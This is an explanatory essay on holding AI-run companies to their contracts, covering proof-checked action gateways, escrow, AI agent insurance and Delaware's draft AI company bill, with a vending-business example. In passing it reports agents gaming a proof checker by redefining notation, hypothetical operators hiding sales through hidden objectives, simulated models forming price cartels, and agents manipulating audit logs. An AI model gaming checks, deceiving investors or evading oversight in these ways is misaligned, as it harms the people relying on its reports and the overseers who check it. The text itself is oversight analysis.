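| The Airlock's software and the machine it runs on | They run the agreed program unaltered | The machine's owner forges the attestation |
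| The models of the tools | They include everything a tool might cause | A hotel adds a fee that the model left out |
| The outside services | They keep to their own limits and promises | A hotel cancels a confirmed room |
| The expert | Its verdicts reflect what the parties care about | A hotel writes its description to please the rating model |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own password for the bank account |

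The proof checker seems the safest of these, but it still needs care. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, AI agents have already exploited a system for submitting Lean proofs by redefining its notation. If an agent can redefine the statement it has to prove as "true", its proof will be valid but worthless. The Airlock therefore writes each statement itself, from definitions the agent cannot change.

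The paper's view of hardware is more optimistic. It suggests that anyone may host an Airlock, because remote attestation lets the parties check what is running. This claim seems too strong given the recent attacks on enclaves, and an investor should still insist on an independent host.

Relying on the expert brings back some of the problems that the proofs avoid. If the expert wrongly rates a bad hotel 9, the agent can still prove that booking it satisfies the contract. The parties can test the expert on difficult examples beforehand, specify what evidence it sees, and choose a different model from the one that runs the agent. Secrets can also leak if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, because that company receives whatever the agent reads, even though the Airlock checks every action.

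Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that before signing, the parties list each remaining assumption, the person or company responsible for it, and what will happen if it fails. Deposits or insurance could cover some of these failures. This may be one of the more useful consequences for an investor, because she can assess a bond posted by a payment or hosting company more easily than one posted by an AI operator. She has a fair idea of what those companies want.

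### When the agent has another way to act

Everything else fails without isolation. Suppose the travel agent has committed €1,900 through the Airlock but also has the family's card number. It could then pay another €300 directly, bringing the family's spending to €2,200.

If the Airlock's record still shows €1,900, it satisfies the budget clause but is false. Correcting it to €2,200 breaks the clause. The family is over budget in either case, even though the Airlock has checked every request correctly.

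Adding direct payments to the models of the tools would not help. The agent could make such a payment while any other action was running, so it could never prove that spending would stay within the budget during that action. The Airlock would have to reject every request, including harmless ones, so the travel agent might be unable to read its email.

The practical solution is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only network connection, if the contract allows one, is to the provider of the agent's model. The Airlock keeps the passwords and cards. This restrains the agent but not its owner, so a vending company's bank would also have to refuse instructions from the founder.

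### Two clauses for the vending company

The vending investor could use an Airlock to limit the operator's spending and protect her share of card sales. For the spending limit, suppose the company agrees that the operator will commit at most 10 a month to suppliers, including fees.

The paper's payment ledger suits this kind of check. Before the operator pays a supplier, the Airlock writes the maximum amount in the ledger and only then requests a single-use card with that limit from the payment company. If b is the total in this month's ledger and q is the new limit, the operator must prove that b + q ≤ 10. If the ledger already holds 7, an order for stock with a limit of 2.5 passes, because it brings the total to 9.5. A further order with a limit of 1 would bring it to 10.5, so the Airlock would block it.

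The order of the steps matters. If the Airlock waited for receipts before updating the ledger, the operator could place five orders for 9 before the first receipt arrived. Recording the limit first ensures that

actual charges ≤ card limits ≤ amounts in the ledger ≤ 10

as long as the payment company never charges more than a card's limit. If a supplier charges only 2 against a limit of 2.5, the ledger still counts 2.5, because another charge might follow. The cap is therefore slightly stricter than it looks.

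The clause for card sales is harder to write because clauses must hold at every instant. "The investor has always received at least 30% of card sales" fails as soon as a customer pays 1, because the investor hasn't yet received her 0.30.

A version that can hold continuously protects her money while it waits in the account. Let R be the total card sales received so far and X the total that has left the account for anyone except the investor. The clause is then

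X ≤ 0.7R

Each evening, the Airlock's control routine sends her whatever share has built up. If card sales are 10 and the operator has spent 6, it can spend another 1 but not another 1.5, because that would bring X to 7.5.

Disputed card payments reduce the amount the operator can safely spend. If a customer complains to her bank, the card network may take the money back without going through the Airlock. The model must include that possibility, so the operator has to leave a margin. If the network could take back at most 0.5, the operator could safely spend 6.5 of the 10 rather than 7.

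The spending cap limits how much the operator can lose to fraud or a foolish purchase. The split affects how soon the investor gets her 150.

| Situation | From digital-currency sales | From card sales | Monthly total | Months to reach 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original smart contract alone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| With the split, all card sales reach the protected account | 3 | 3 | 6 | 25 |
| With the split, 6 of the 10 in card sales go to another account | 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 36 |
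| With the split, poor stocking halves all sales | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 50 |

The second row closes the original gap completely, but the Airlock is only part of the reason. The clause works only if the payment company sends card sales to an account that nobody else controls. A payment company willing to do that could probably send the investor her 30% directly.

The two clauses are also simple sums, so an ordinary program could check them without asking the operator for a proof. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that fixed rules can enforce terms of this kind. Proofs become more valuable when the terms are too complicated for a program to decide without one, or when a simple rule would forbid too many safe actions. For this company, most of the benefit comes from keeping the money and passwords away from the operator.

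### Money and work outside the contract

The third row of the table is the second-account problem again. The operator cannot open a second account if it acts only through the Airlock and none of its tools can open one. But the founder can open one and connect some of the machines' card readers to it. The Airlock cannot check those payments because they never reach it, though test purchases might reveal the account.

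In the last row, the operator lets the machines run half empty, but nobody steals anything. Both clauses hold throughout, and the investor waits as long as she would have without the split. The clauses protect her share of the sales but don't require the operator to try to sell anything.

Effort is a standard difficulty in the economics of contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare instructions for an AI system with a contract for an employee. Both leave things out because people cannot foresee every situation, writing more terms takes time and money, and an enforcer cannot verify some of the things that matter. They conclude that gaps in an AI system's objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

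Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why rewarding whatever the investor can measure can backfire when a job has several parts. If a repair shop pays its mechanics for each completed repair, they have a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Teachers paid for test scores may teach less of anything the test leaves out. Sometimes the better contract rewards the measurable part less, or not at all.

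The vending company could easily make this mistake. Suppose the contract releases a bonus whenever monthly sales reach 20. The operator buys cans for 1.00 and sells them for 0.80, which attracts many more customers. For each can sold, the investor receives 0.24 and the company keeps 0.56 towards a replacement. If the company pays for new stock only out of sales, 100 cans bring in enough to buy 56, and those bring in enough to buy 31. The company eventually runs out of stock, even though sales look excellent for a while and every clause holds.

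### Terms that say the wrong thing

The investor could add a clause that forbids sales below cost. This would stop the operator from selling the cans at 0.80, but also from selling chocolate at half price the day before it expires, so the company would have to throw the chocolate away. A shop manager would probably ignore the rule in that case, and the investor would be glad, but the Airlock would enforce it.

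She could write an exception for stock that is about to expire. Then the operator might order chocolate with a short shelf life and sell it cheaply to a friend of the founder. She could appoint an expert to judge which discounts are reasonable, but the expert would probably rely on the operator's account of the stock. Each fix makes the contract longer and still leaves some decisions to business judgement.

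Contracts between people survive such gaps partly because they include terms the parties don't write down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

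An Airlock enforces only the written clauses, so it permits any action that satisfies them, even one the parties would not have agreed to. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a family's travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but mistakenly omits that the dates must match. The agent could satisfy every clause and collect its fee for a trip the family can't use.

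They suggest that AI assistants could draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for bad results that the clauses allow. An assistant might show the vending investor that the operator could spend the full 10 for a month on stale crisps from the founder's brother. She could then require approved suppliers before paying anything. This seems a sensible use of AI, since finding one bad result is easier than foreseeing all of them, but finding none would not show that the contract was complete.

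The investor should therefore also keep an ordinary written contract with the company, which should prevail if it conflicts with the clauses. A court could still find that the company had a duty not to give away its stock. As before, she would need proof and someone to sue, but the Airlock's log of accepted requests would be better evidence than records written by the operator.

Someone also has to decide what happens when neither the clauses nor the written contract covers a situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount a well-known result in economics that ownership should go to the side whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint profit. In a vending company, that might well be the operator. But ownership improves those decisions only if profit motivates the owner, and an investor who suspects the operator of having a hidden objective can't assume that profit motivates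 it. She has a better case for keeping the right to replace the operator.

### Several agents and other people

The paper covers one agent under one contract. A real vending company might use one agent to set prices and another to buy stock. If only the purchasing agent ran inside an Airlock, the pricing agent could still sell everything at a loss. Even if both ran inside Airlocks, one might spend money that the other's proof assumed was available. Ciliberto and colleagues leave shared resources and chains of subcontractors to a second paper.

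They also warn that reliable commitments can help people who want to harm others. In Andon Labs' simulations, several Claude models formed price cartels, and the members always had a reason to cheat. An Airlock with a clause against selling water below $3 would remove that temptation and make the cartel stronger. The authors suggest Airlock providers could require extra approval or disclosure for some contracts, but a provider would first have to recognise a cartel's pricing clause among thousands of ordinary ones.

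## Escrow services and insurers that stand behind an agent

An Airlock can protect the investor's share of the money that reaches it, but it can't make the founder declare a second card account or keep the machines full. If the founder breaks those promises, someone has to pay the investor. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how a party can support an exchange by posting a hostage, something valuable that it loses if it breaks the deal. He observed that such commitments appear mainly alongside specialized, irreversible investments. The vending investor's 100 is a fair example of such an investment, because she can't withdraw it once the company has spent it on machines.

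A bond is a type of hostage in which the poster puts up money. *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of research, describes how a hostage can bind the party who posts it, compensate the other side, and signal something about the poster. In an AI-run company, the signal comes from the founder. He would hesitate to post a bond of 50 from his own money if he had planted a trigger phrase in the prompt, but he may know no more than the investor about a hidden objective that arose in training.

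The investor could also abuse the bond. If she can prove a breach 80% of the time, deterring a breach that gains the operator 40 takes a bond of 50. Paying her the whole 50 for a loss of 40 would give her a reason to allege breaches that never happened. The contract could pay her 40 and send the other 10 to a charity.

A guarantor is a third party that promises to pay if the company doesn't. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of construction, where a contractor buys a performance bond from an insurer or surety (a firm that guarantees other people's obligations), which then bears the risk that the project fails. The investor has to check whether the guarantor has the money and whether the contract obliges it to pay. Both are easier to establish than a language model's goals, because the investor can read the guarantor's accounts and a court can seize the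 guarantor's assets. The guarantor's money is in addition to any minimum capital the company must keep available, which Delaware's bill for companies managed by AI would require.

### Nava's escrow

Nava, a startup that raised $8.3 million in April 2026, holds a user's funds in escrow until an agent's proposed transaction passes a check. The check compares the transaction's likely outcome with what the user intended (Kubinec, 2026, *Nava raises $8.3 million in seed funding*).

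Suppose a user tells an agent to exchange 2 ether for digital dollars and to accept a price at most 0.5% worse than the one quoted. The agent builds the transaction and submits it, with the user's instruction, to a checking program. According to Nava's *The Arbiter*, the program applies up to 18 fixed rules and then asks a language model up to five broader questions. The rules cover details such as the amount, the type of coin, the deadline and whether a party is under sanctions. The language model judges whether the transaction as a whole fits the request and looks for signs of manipulation. Users choose which checking services must approve a transaction and how many approvals it needs.

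A plain transfer of coins, the closest thing to paying a supplier, goes through only about eight of the fixed checks, and the language model doesn't check it at all. If a scammer persuaded the vending operator that a supplier had changed its payment address, a well-formed payment to the scammer might pass these checks.

The investor has a more basic problem, because the check protects the user, which here is the company. If the founder tells the operator to send the investor 1.2 and keep the rest, a payment of 1.2 matches his intent. For the check to protect her, the contract itself would have to serve as the instruction, and she would need a say in who does the checking.

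Kubinec reports that Nava will publish the reasoning behind each decision on a blockchain, where other AIs can consult it. Nava says each record includes the result of every check, the final verdict and, if the check ran in a secure enclave, the attestation. But Chowdhry's *Nava AI* describes the logged traces as encrypted, so it is unclear how much an outsider could read. An investor would want the right to decrypt her own company's records. In September 2026 Nava still labelled its products a developer preview.

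If the check wrongly approves a transaction, the blockchain executes it and the money is gone. Nava advertises "financial coverage", and its launch announcement, reproduced in MetaTrader's *Nava Emerges from Stealth With $8.3M Seed Round*, promises "economic backstops". Neither specifies an amount or who would pay. Kubinec writes that Nava plans to release a digital currency for underwriting agents' actions. Unless a user has a separate agreement, the user probably bears the loss. Nava's escrow is mainly a way to prevent losses, and its checker has no obvious money at stake in being right.

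### Adding someone who pays

Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard, which specifies who pays. In their example, Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a fee of $2. The fee stays in escrow until an evaluator confirms the exchange. This protects the fee but not the $10, which the agent needs before anyone can check its work.

An underwriter therefore offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20, provided the agent's company posts $1 as collateral. If the agent loses the money in a way the policy covers, Andy files a claim and the underwriter pays his loss up to the agreed limit. If Andy declines the cover, he has to sign a statement accepting the whole risk.

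If a failure loses all $10 and the underwriter keeps the $1 collateral, its net loss is $9. A $0.20 premium covers that loss only if fewer than about 2.2% of jobs fail, and the underwriter's own costs lower that limit further. Andy can infer from the price that a firm with money at stake is betting on a failure rate below that limit, though he still doesn't know how reliable the agent is.

Someone still has to decide whether the job failed. For a currency exchange, a bank receipt settles the question. Hidden card sales may leave no receipt, and the evaluator would then be as short of evidence as an oracle.

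### What AIUC tests and covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance for AI agents. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC wrote a safety standard, AIUC-1, and ties its insurance to the results of independent audits against that standard. As part of the process, testers attack an agent to see whether they can make it fail, according to Why You Should Join.

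TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the standard has 50 requirements, and that AIUC modelled it on security audits and Moody's credit ratings. Moody's is an awkward model because the companies it rates pay its fees, and it gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2008. An insurer should have more reason to be strict, because it pays claims when it misjudges a risk. But traditional insurers back AIUC's policies, so they would bear some of the cost of a lax audit.

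The policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, covers financial losses from an agent's false statements and from data leaks. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Armilla, a competitor backed by Lloyd's syndicates, covers up to $25 million for failures such as poor performance and false output.

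No insurer appears to have announced a paid claim on a policy specifically for AI agents, so it is hard to know how these policies work in a dispute. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, mostly using insurers' public material. They warn that their results describe what insurers claim to cover, and that the contracts may be narrower.

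For the vending company, a policy like ElevenLabs' might cover the loss if the operator told customers to pay into an account it had invented, as Claudius did. If the operator hid card sales from the investor, the policy probably wouldn't cover her loss, even with a $50 million limit, because hiding sales is neither a data leak nor the usual sort of AI error.

### Why other insurers want out

Most businesses have no special AI policy and would have to claim on ordinary policies, which often don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a report by AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is of this kind. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some people in the industry dismiss such warnings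 as part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC has an interest in the conclusion, but insurers that never considered AI didn't include its risk in their premiums.

Many insurers are responding by removing AI coverage from their ordinary policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W.R. Berkley had proposed excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions that year. State regulators approved over 80% of such requests.

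CSIS gives three main reasons. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or how carefully they supervise them. One faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at the same time. Insurers also have no stable record of what a typical loss costs. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars for its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

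The third reason is weaker than it looks, because insurers don't need to charge one price for risks as different as a chatbot's bad advice and a copyright dispute. If a policy pays at most 40 when a vending company hides sales, the insurer knows the size of the risk but will find it hard to estimate how often it will pay.

Insurers have withdrawn less completely than the filings suggest. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. But in July, the organisation that writes standard American policy forms confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. In late 2026 a company could buy some AI cover, but it had to check both the new policy and its old ones at each renewal.

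### Pricing the vending company's promise

Hua and colleagues describe a premium as the insurer's expected loss plus an extra charge for its costs, capital and profit. Suppose an insurer promises the investor 40 if she proves that the operator hid card sales, and adds a quarter to its expected loss. Let q be the chance of a breach over the 25 months, p the chance that she can prove one, and B a bond from the company that pays before the insurer does. Then

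premium = 1.25 × q × p × (40 − B)

The table assumes, as before, that 10% of operators have a costly hidden objective and that a good audit cuts this share to about 4.5%.

| Arrangement | q | p | B | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit, weak records | 10% | 0.5 | 0 | 2.50 |
| No audit, independent card records | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Audit and card records | 4.5% | 0.8 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Audit, card records and a bond | 4.5% | 0.8 | 10 | 1.35 |

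The first policy costs less than the second only because it pays less often. Better records make a claim easier to prove, so they raise the premium unless they also discourage breaches. An investor should ask what evidence each insurer will accept before comparing prices.

Insurers are well placed to spread the cost of an audit across companies that run on the same model. An audit that saves 2.20 in premium for one company saves 2,200 in total for a thousand.

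Insurance can cover most of the investor's loss for only 1.80, but it leaves the operator as likely to cheat as before. The bond of 10 in the last row lowers the premium, but at p = 0.8 an operator that cheats loses only 8 on average, far less than the 40 it could gain. Deterring the breach would take the full bond of 50, half of what the investor put in.

The investor could avoid the problem of proof by buying insurance with a different trigger. Munich Re sells a policy that pays when an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. A similar policy for the investor would pay whenever she received less than 6 in a month, whatever the reason, so it would also cover bad luck. If one company in five fell short by 30 because people bought fewer snacks, covering those shortfalls would add 7.50 to the premium. The cost of covering every breach would bring the premium to nearly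 10, and the investor would have turned her share of sales into something close to a guaranteed loan.

The company should pay the whole premium at the start, whichever policy the investor chooses. An operator that paid monthly could let the policy lapse just before it stopped paying her.

### A thousand companies on one model

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vending companies for 40 each, each company has a 5% chance of a breach, and investors can prove every breach. The insurer expects to pay 2,000 in claims and collects 2,500 in premiums, a quarter more than the expected claims.

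If the companies fail independently, about 50 of them will breach. The chance that more than 70 will breach is well under 1%, and 70 claims would cost 2,800. The insurer therefore needs only a modest reserve on top of its premiums.

Now suppose that all 1,000 companies run the same model, and there is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden objective that makes every company hide sales. The expected claims are still 2,000, but the insurer will most likely owe nothing, and otherwise it will owe 40,000. If it had only the premiums, it would fail just when every investor had a claim, and each would get 2.50 of her 40.

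Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who has made this argument in several forums, told the Financial Times that insurers can absorb one very large AI loss, but not a provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Leung and colleagues consider such linked losses the one new problem in insuring AI. The problem may be new only in degree, since CSIS compares it to the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted companies worldwide in 2024. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, also accepts that correlated behaviour and dependence on shared suppliers are risks.

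The example is somewhat exaggerated. Companies on the same model have different prompts, owners and opportunities to cheat, so a shared flaw would not affect them all in the same month. An insurer can also limit how many customers it accepts per model. With 20 unrelated models and 50 companies on each, one bad model would cost 2,000, which the premiums would cover. But a few providers supply most of the leading models, and two versions from one provider may share a flaw.

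*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AIUC's report, suggests ways to spread the most catastrophic losses, such as a fund owned jointly by AI developers, bonds whose buyers lose money in a disaster, and government support. Governments have given similar support for nuclear accidents and terrorism but are unlikely to do so for losses from vending machines, so the investor should check whether her policy limits the insurer's total payments for one model. If the limit in the example were 10,000, she would receive 10 in the bad case, even if the insurer were solvent.

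### Whether cover makes people careless

A founder whose insurer pays for the operator's misconduct has less reason to watch the operator. Suppose careful checks would cost him 1 and cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. With p = 0.8 and a loss of 40, the checks would save 1.6 in claims. If the premium is fixed, the insurer keeps that 1.6 and the founder loses 1, so he won't do the checks. Making him pay the first 10 of any claim isn't enough, because the checks would then save him only 0.4. He would have to bear at least 25 of the 40 for the checks to cover their cost.

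An insurer could instead cut the premium by 1.3 for companies that carry out the checks. Both sides would be better off, but the insurer has to know that the checks took place. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. The insurers may also have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

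According to CSIS, cyber insurers lacked shared data on incidents and had no good way to see inside their customers' systems. An AI-run company could be easier to inspect than one run by people, because its operator's instructions and payments leave electronic records. The insurer could require a copy of each record as it is made, before the company can edit it. That would help with payments through known accounts, but not with payments taken through a card reader that the founder has connected to a secret account.

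### When the breach is deliberate

Insurance normally covers accidents. Leung and colleagues list the absence of intentional acts as a condition of insurability and describe the exclusion of such acts as longstanding. If the founder tells the operator to hide card sales, which is the case the investor fears most, the company's liability insurer will probably refuse to pay.

Coverage is less clear if the model hides the sales without anyone asking it to. The founder could argue that the loss was an accident because he didn't intend it. The insurer could reply that the company's own system acted on purpose. The wording of older policies may not settle this. CSIS reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, security chiefs were advised to check how their policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover losses caused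 by a rogue agent.

A surety bond is a better fit. It ordinarily pays when the company defaults, whatever the motive, and the surety then tries to recover the money from the company and anyone who signed an agreement to repay it. The vending investor would be the beneficiary, and the bond would define default as any month in which card sales went unreported, regardless of who or what decided to hide them.

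The surety would probably insist that the founder sign for the 40. He would then have a strong reason to supervise the operator, since he would have to repay whatever the surety paid out. His signature would also lower the premium, which for the audited company would fall from 1.80 to 0.45 if the surety could count on recovering 30 from him. If he had no assets, the surety would charge nearly the full price or decline, and the investor would learn that before she handed over her 100.

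## Delaware's bill for companies managed by AI

Investors have to negotiate for a bond, a guarantor or a founder's signature, and a small investor may not get any of them. Company law could give her some protection automatically. Officials in Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, want to create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company, and its owner would have to keep enough money in it. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, 2026, contains the proposed rules.

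### A draft without a sponsor

The project began with House Joint Resolution 7. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then formed a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which approved companies operate under supervision and can get exemptions from some rules. According to Spotlight Delaware, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the bill's main drafter.

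The June draft names no sponsor and has no bill number. At the end of October, Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reported that the full commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Lawmakers could take it up when they return in January 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it imposes a $1,000 annual tax on every AIC. If it passes, the trial would start within six months and last 30 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extended it.

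Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on October 26 to ask for all documents on the proposal by November 9, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Meyer complained that the letter came just before an election and said he would wait for the "political winds" to die down. Comer will probably have less power to press the matter after Democrats take control of the House on January 3 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

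### One member and one manager

An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member (§ 81-401(a)), who appoints an AI agent as manager. The manager runs the business and acts as the company's legal agent (§ 81-301(a)). The company can sue and be sued in its own name, and the member isn't liable for the company's debts merely because of owning it (§ 81-303(a)). If the company loses its AI manager, the member has to run the business and appoint another within 30 days (§ 81-301(d)). That would help the vending investor if a provider retired the operator's model, because the member would have a legal duty to keep the business going.

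During the trial, the member must be a Delaware entity, not an individual (§§ 8001(8)c, 8005(b)(1)). A committee of officials, lawyers and technologists, led by the Secretary of State, decides which applicants to admit.

The vending company would have to change its business to take part. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty" (§ 8007(b)), which by definition excludes individuals. The company couldn't sell crisps to office workers, but it could presumably sell them to an employer that gives them to its staff. The investor might also need to form an LLC and invest through it.

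The test is also slightly too short for her, because it must end within 24 months (§ 8007(a)(2)), when she would have received 144 of her 150. After the test, the member must continue to perform any ongoing duties or find someone else to perform them (§ 8009(c)), which should cover the last payment.

| Provision | How it works | What an outside investor gains |
|---|---|---|
| The member keeps the company "adequately capitalized" (§§ 81-402, 81-403) | Compensation | Money to claim against, and a right to make the member add more |
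| No payout to the member that leaves too little capital (§§ 81-407, 81-408) | Deterrence and compensation | The company can recover the excess from a member who knew |
| A signed record of every action (§ 81-301(c)) | Deterrence | Evidence, if she can obtain it |
| Disclosures before dealing with a counterparty (§ 8008) | Supports compensation | The name and contact details of the member |
| Presumed knowledge and intent (§ 81-103(e), (f)) | Supports compensation | An easier fraud claim against the company |
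| Suspension and dissolution (§§ 8009(e), 81-601) | Prevents further breaches, deters the member | A right to ask a court to step in |

### Limits in the software

None of these provisions makes a first breach impossible. According to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fasken, a stronger rule is central to the sandbox: each company must encode limits on the AI's authority before deployment, and the AI must check every activity against them before going ahead. The June 2 draft contains no such requirement.

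The idea resembles a product sold by Norm Ai, the company working with Delaware on the framework. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, describes how Norm Ai's staff encode a company's limits and a second AI checks each action in real time. Unlike the Airlock, which requires a proof, this system relies on the second AI's judgement. The Innovation Attorney expects that an unauthorised contract the second AI missed would probably still bind the company, provided the other side had no way of knowing about the limit. The vending investor might then have to share the company's assets with a supplier that the operator had no authority to use.

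The draft limits a company through its statement of purpose, a reasonably detailed public description of the business. This limit is legal rather than technical, and fairly loose. A company set up to run vending machines could buy crisps from its founder's brother at triple the usual price and still be acting within its purpose. However, the committee can attach conditions when it admits a company (§ 8006(d)(5)), so it could require encoded limits without a change to the bill.

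### Putting money into a company with one owner

The investor can't buy 30% of an AIC, because the member may transfer its interest only as a whole (§ 81-502(a)). She can't take part of the interest as collateral either, because the draft counts a pledge as a transfer.

| Route | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lend to the AIC | She ranks ahead of the member and can enforce its duty to add capital | She sees the records only if the loan contract lets her |
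| Buy a share of the AIC's sales | She gains if the business grows | She may not count as a creditor until a payment is overdue |
| Buy shares in the member | The member can see all the AIC's records | The AIC's creditors are ahead of her |

A loan seems the safest option, because the draft gives its strongest remedies to creditors and doesn't define "creditor". A fixed payment also fits Townsend's argument that debt needs less checking than a share of results. She could take the vending machines as collateral too, since the restriction on pledges covers the member's interest, not the company's property.

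Shares in the member give her better access to information. Section 81-705 lets the member see any record the AIC keeps, but the only outsider with this right is a former member. She might therefore lend 95 and pay 5 for a small stake in the member, on condition that the member passes the records on to her.

Either way, she needs to look at the member's other business. A member that enters bankruptcy stops being the member (§ 81-401(c)(3)), and an AIC without a member dissolves (§ 81-601(a)(3)). If the founder's parent company also ran a restaurant that failed, the restaurant's debts could bankrupt the parent and close a healthy vending business. She should ask for a parent that does nothing but own the AIC.

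### The duty to add capital

To be "adequately capitalized" (§ 81-102(1)), an AIC must be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or short-term securities. The draft does not specify the minimum amount.

Suppose the minimum is 20 and the investor lends 100, which the company spends on machines. The member contributes 21 in cash, bringing assets to 121, just above the required 120. Later the machines are worth only 70. With the 21 in cash, the company has assets of 91 and still owes 100, so the member must add more than 29. If the member refuses, a creditor can enforce the duty on the company's behalf (§ 81-403(c)).

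The owners of an ordinary LLC generally have no duty to contribute more than they agreed to. Read literally, the member's duty under the bill comes close to a guarantee of the company's debts, which is in tension with the limited liability provided by § 81-303. A court might read the duty more narrowly, and the member could try to limit its exposure by dissolving the company, which it may do at any time.

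The duty has other weaknesses from the investor's point of view:

- Any money she wins goes to the company, where other creditors can claim it too.
- The member may have nothing left. It has to prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies (§ 8005(c)(9)), but the draft sets no continuing test of the member's own finances.
- Money in a pledged or restricted account doesn't count as cash (§ 81-102(4)b). A company with a minimum of 20 that also posts a bond of 20 for the investor would need 40.
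- The AIC must reimburse the member for some costs of lawsuits against it (§ 81-704(a)). The exceptions cover disloyalty and improper payouts but not a failure to add capital, so a member could try to recover its contribution from the company that had just received it.

The last of these looks like a drafting slip that one more exception would fix. A related gap is more troubling, because the member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care (§ 81-405), but only the member can sue in the AIC's name (§ 81-702). If a founder held the AIC through a holding company and had the AIC overpay his brother, he would have to authorise the lawsuit against his own holding company. A receiver might be able to bring the claim after dissolution, but by then the money could be gone.

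The cash rule's definition covers currency, bank balances and short-term securities, but probably not coins in a digital wallet. A useful side effect is that the company would need to keep at least the required minimum in forms that a court can usually reach.

### Who checks the log

The manager must document every action in a signed record (§ 81-301(c)). For the sandbox, a record includes everything the agent receives or produces (§ 8001(10)b), and the member must keep the records for two years after the test. The Secretary of State's office can inspect them but can share them only with public authorities (§ 8011). An investor would have to obtain them through her contract or a lawsuit.

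Fasken asks how anyone can verify compliance if the operating agent can influence the evidence, and points to reports of agents that manipulated records and audit logs. State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs. The June 2 draft doesn't require such a review, and a lawyer who read only the operator's own account would be unlikely to notice an omission.

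Suppose card sales are 10, but the operator writes 4 in the log and signs the entry. The signature shows which agent wrote the entry, but not that the figure is true. The operator might instead write 10 and change it to 4 before anyone looks.

The company could send a hash of each day's log to its registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for it, every evening, which would expose the later change. Under § 81-109(b), that firm must have a staffed office in Delaware and serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, so it would be fairly independent. A hash can't expose an entry that was false from the start, so the investor again needs the payment company's statement for that. With that statement, the log becomes valuable, because a signed entry of 4 is much better evidence of fraud than a missing payment.

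### What the law would presume the AI knew

To win a fraud case, a plaintiff usually has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false, which is difficult when a language model made the statement. Under § 81-103(e), a court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent possesses, retains, or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. Under § 81-103(f), the court would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would foresee.

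If the operator had the payment company's statement, the investor would not need to show what happened inside the model when it reported 4. She also wouldn't have to show at the outset whether the operator made a mistake, was tricked or chose to deceive her. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would rebut the presumption, and Fasken considers its practical effect uncertain.

The reference to training makes the presumption very broad. The two agents in Anthropic's office shop nearly agreed to a contract that would have broken the 1958 ban on onion futures. Their training data very likely included that law, so a Delaware court might presume that they knew it. A human manager can't usually escape liability by pleading ignorance of the law either.

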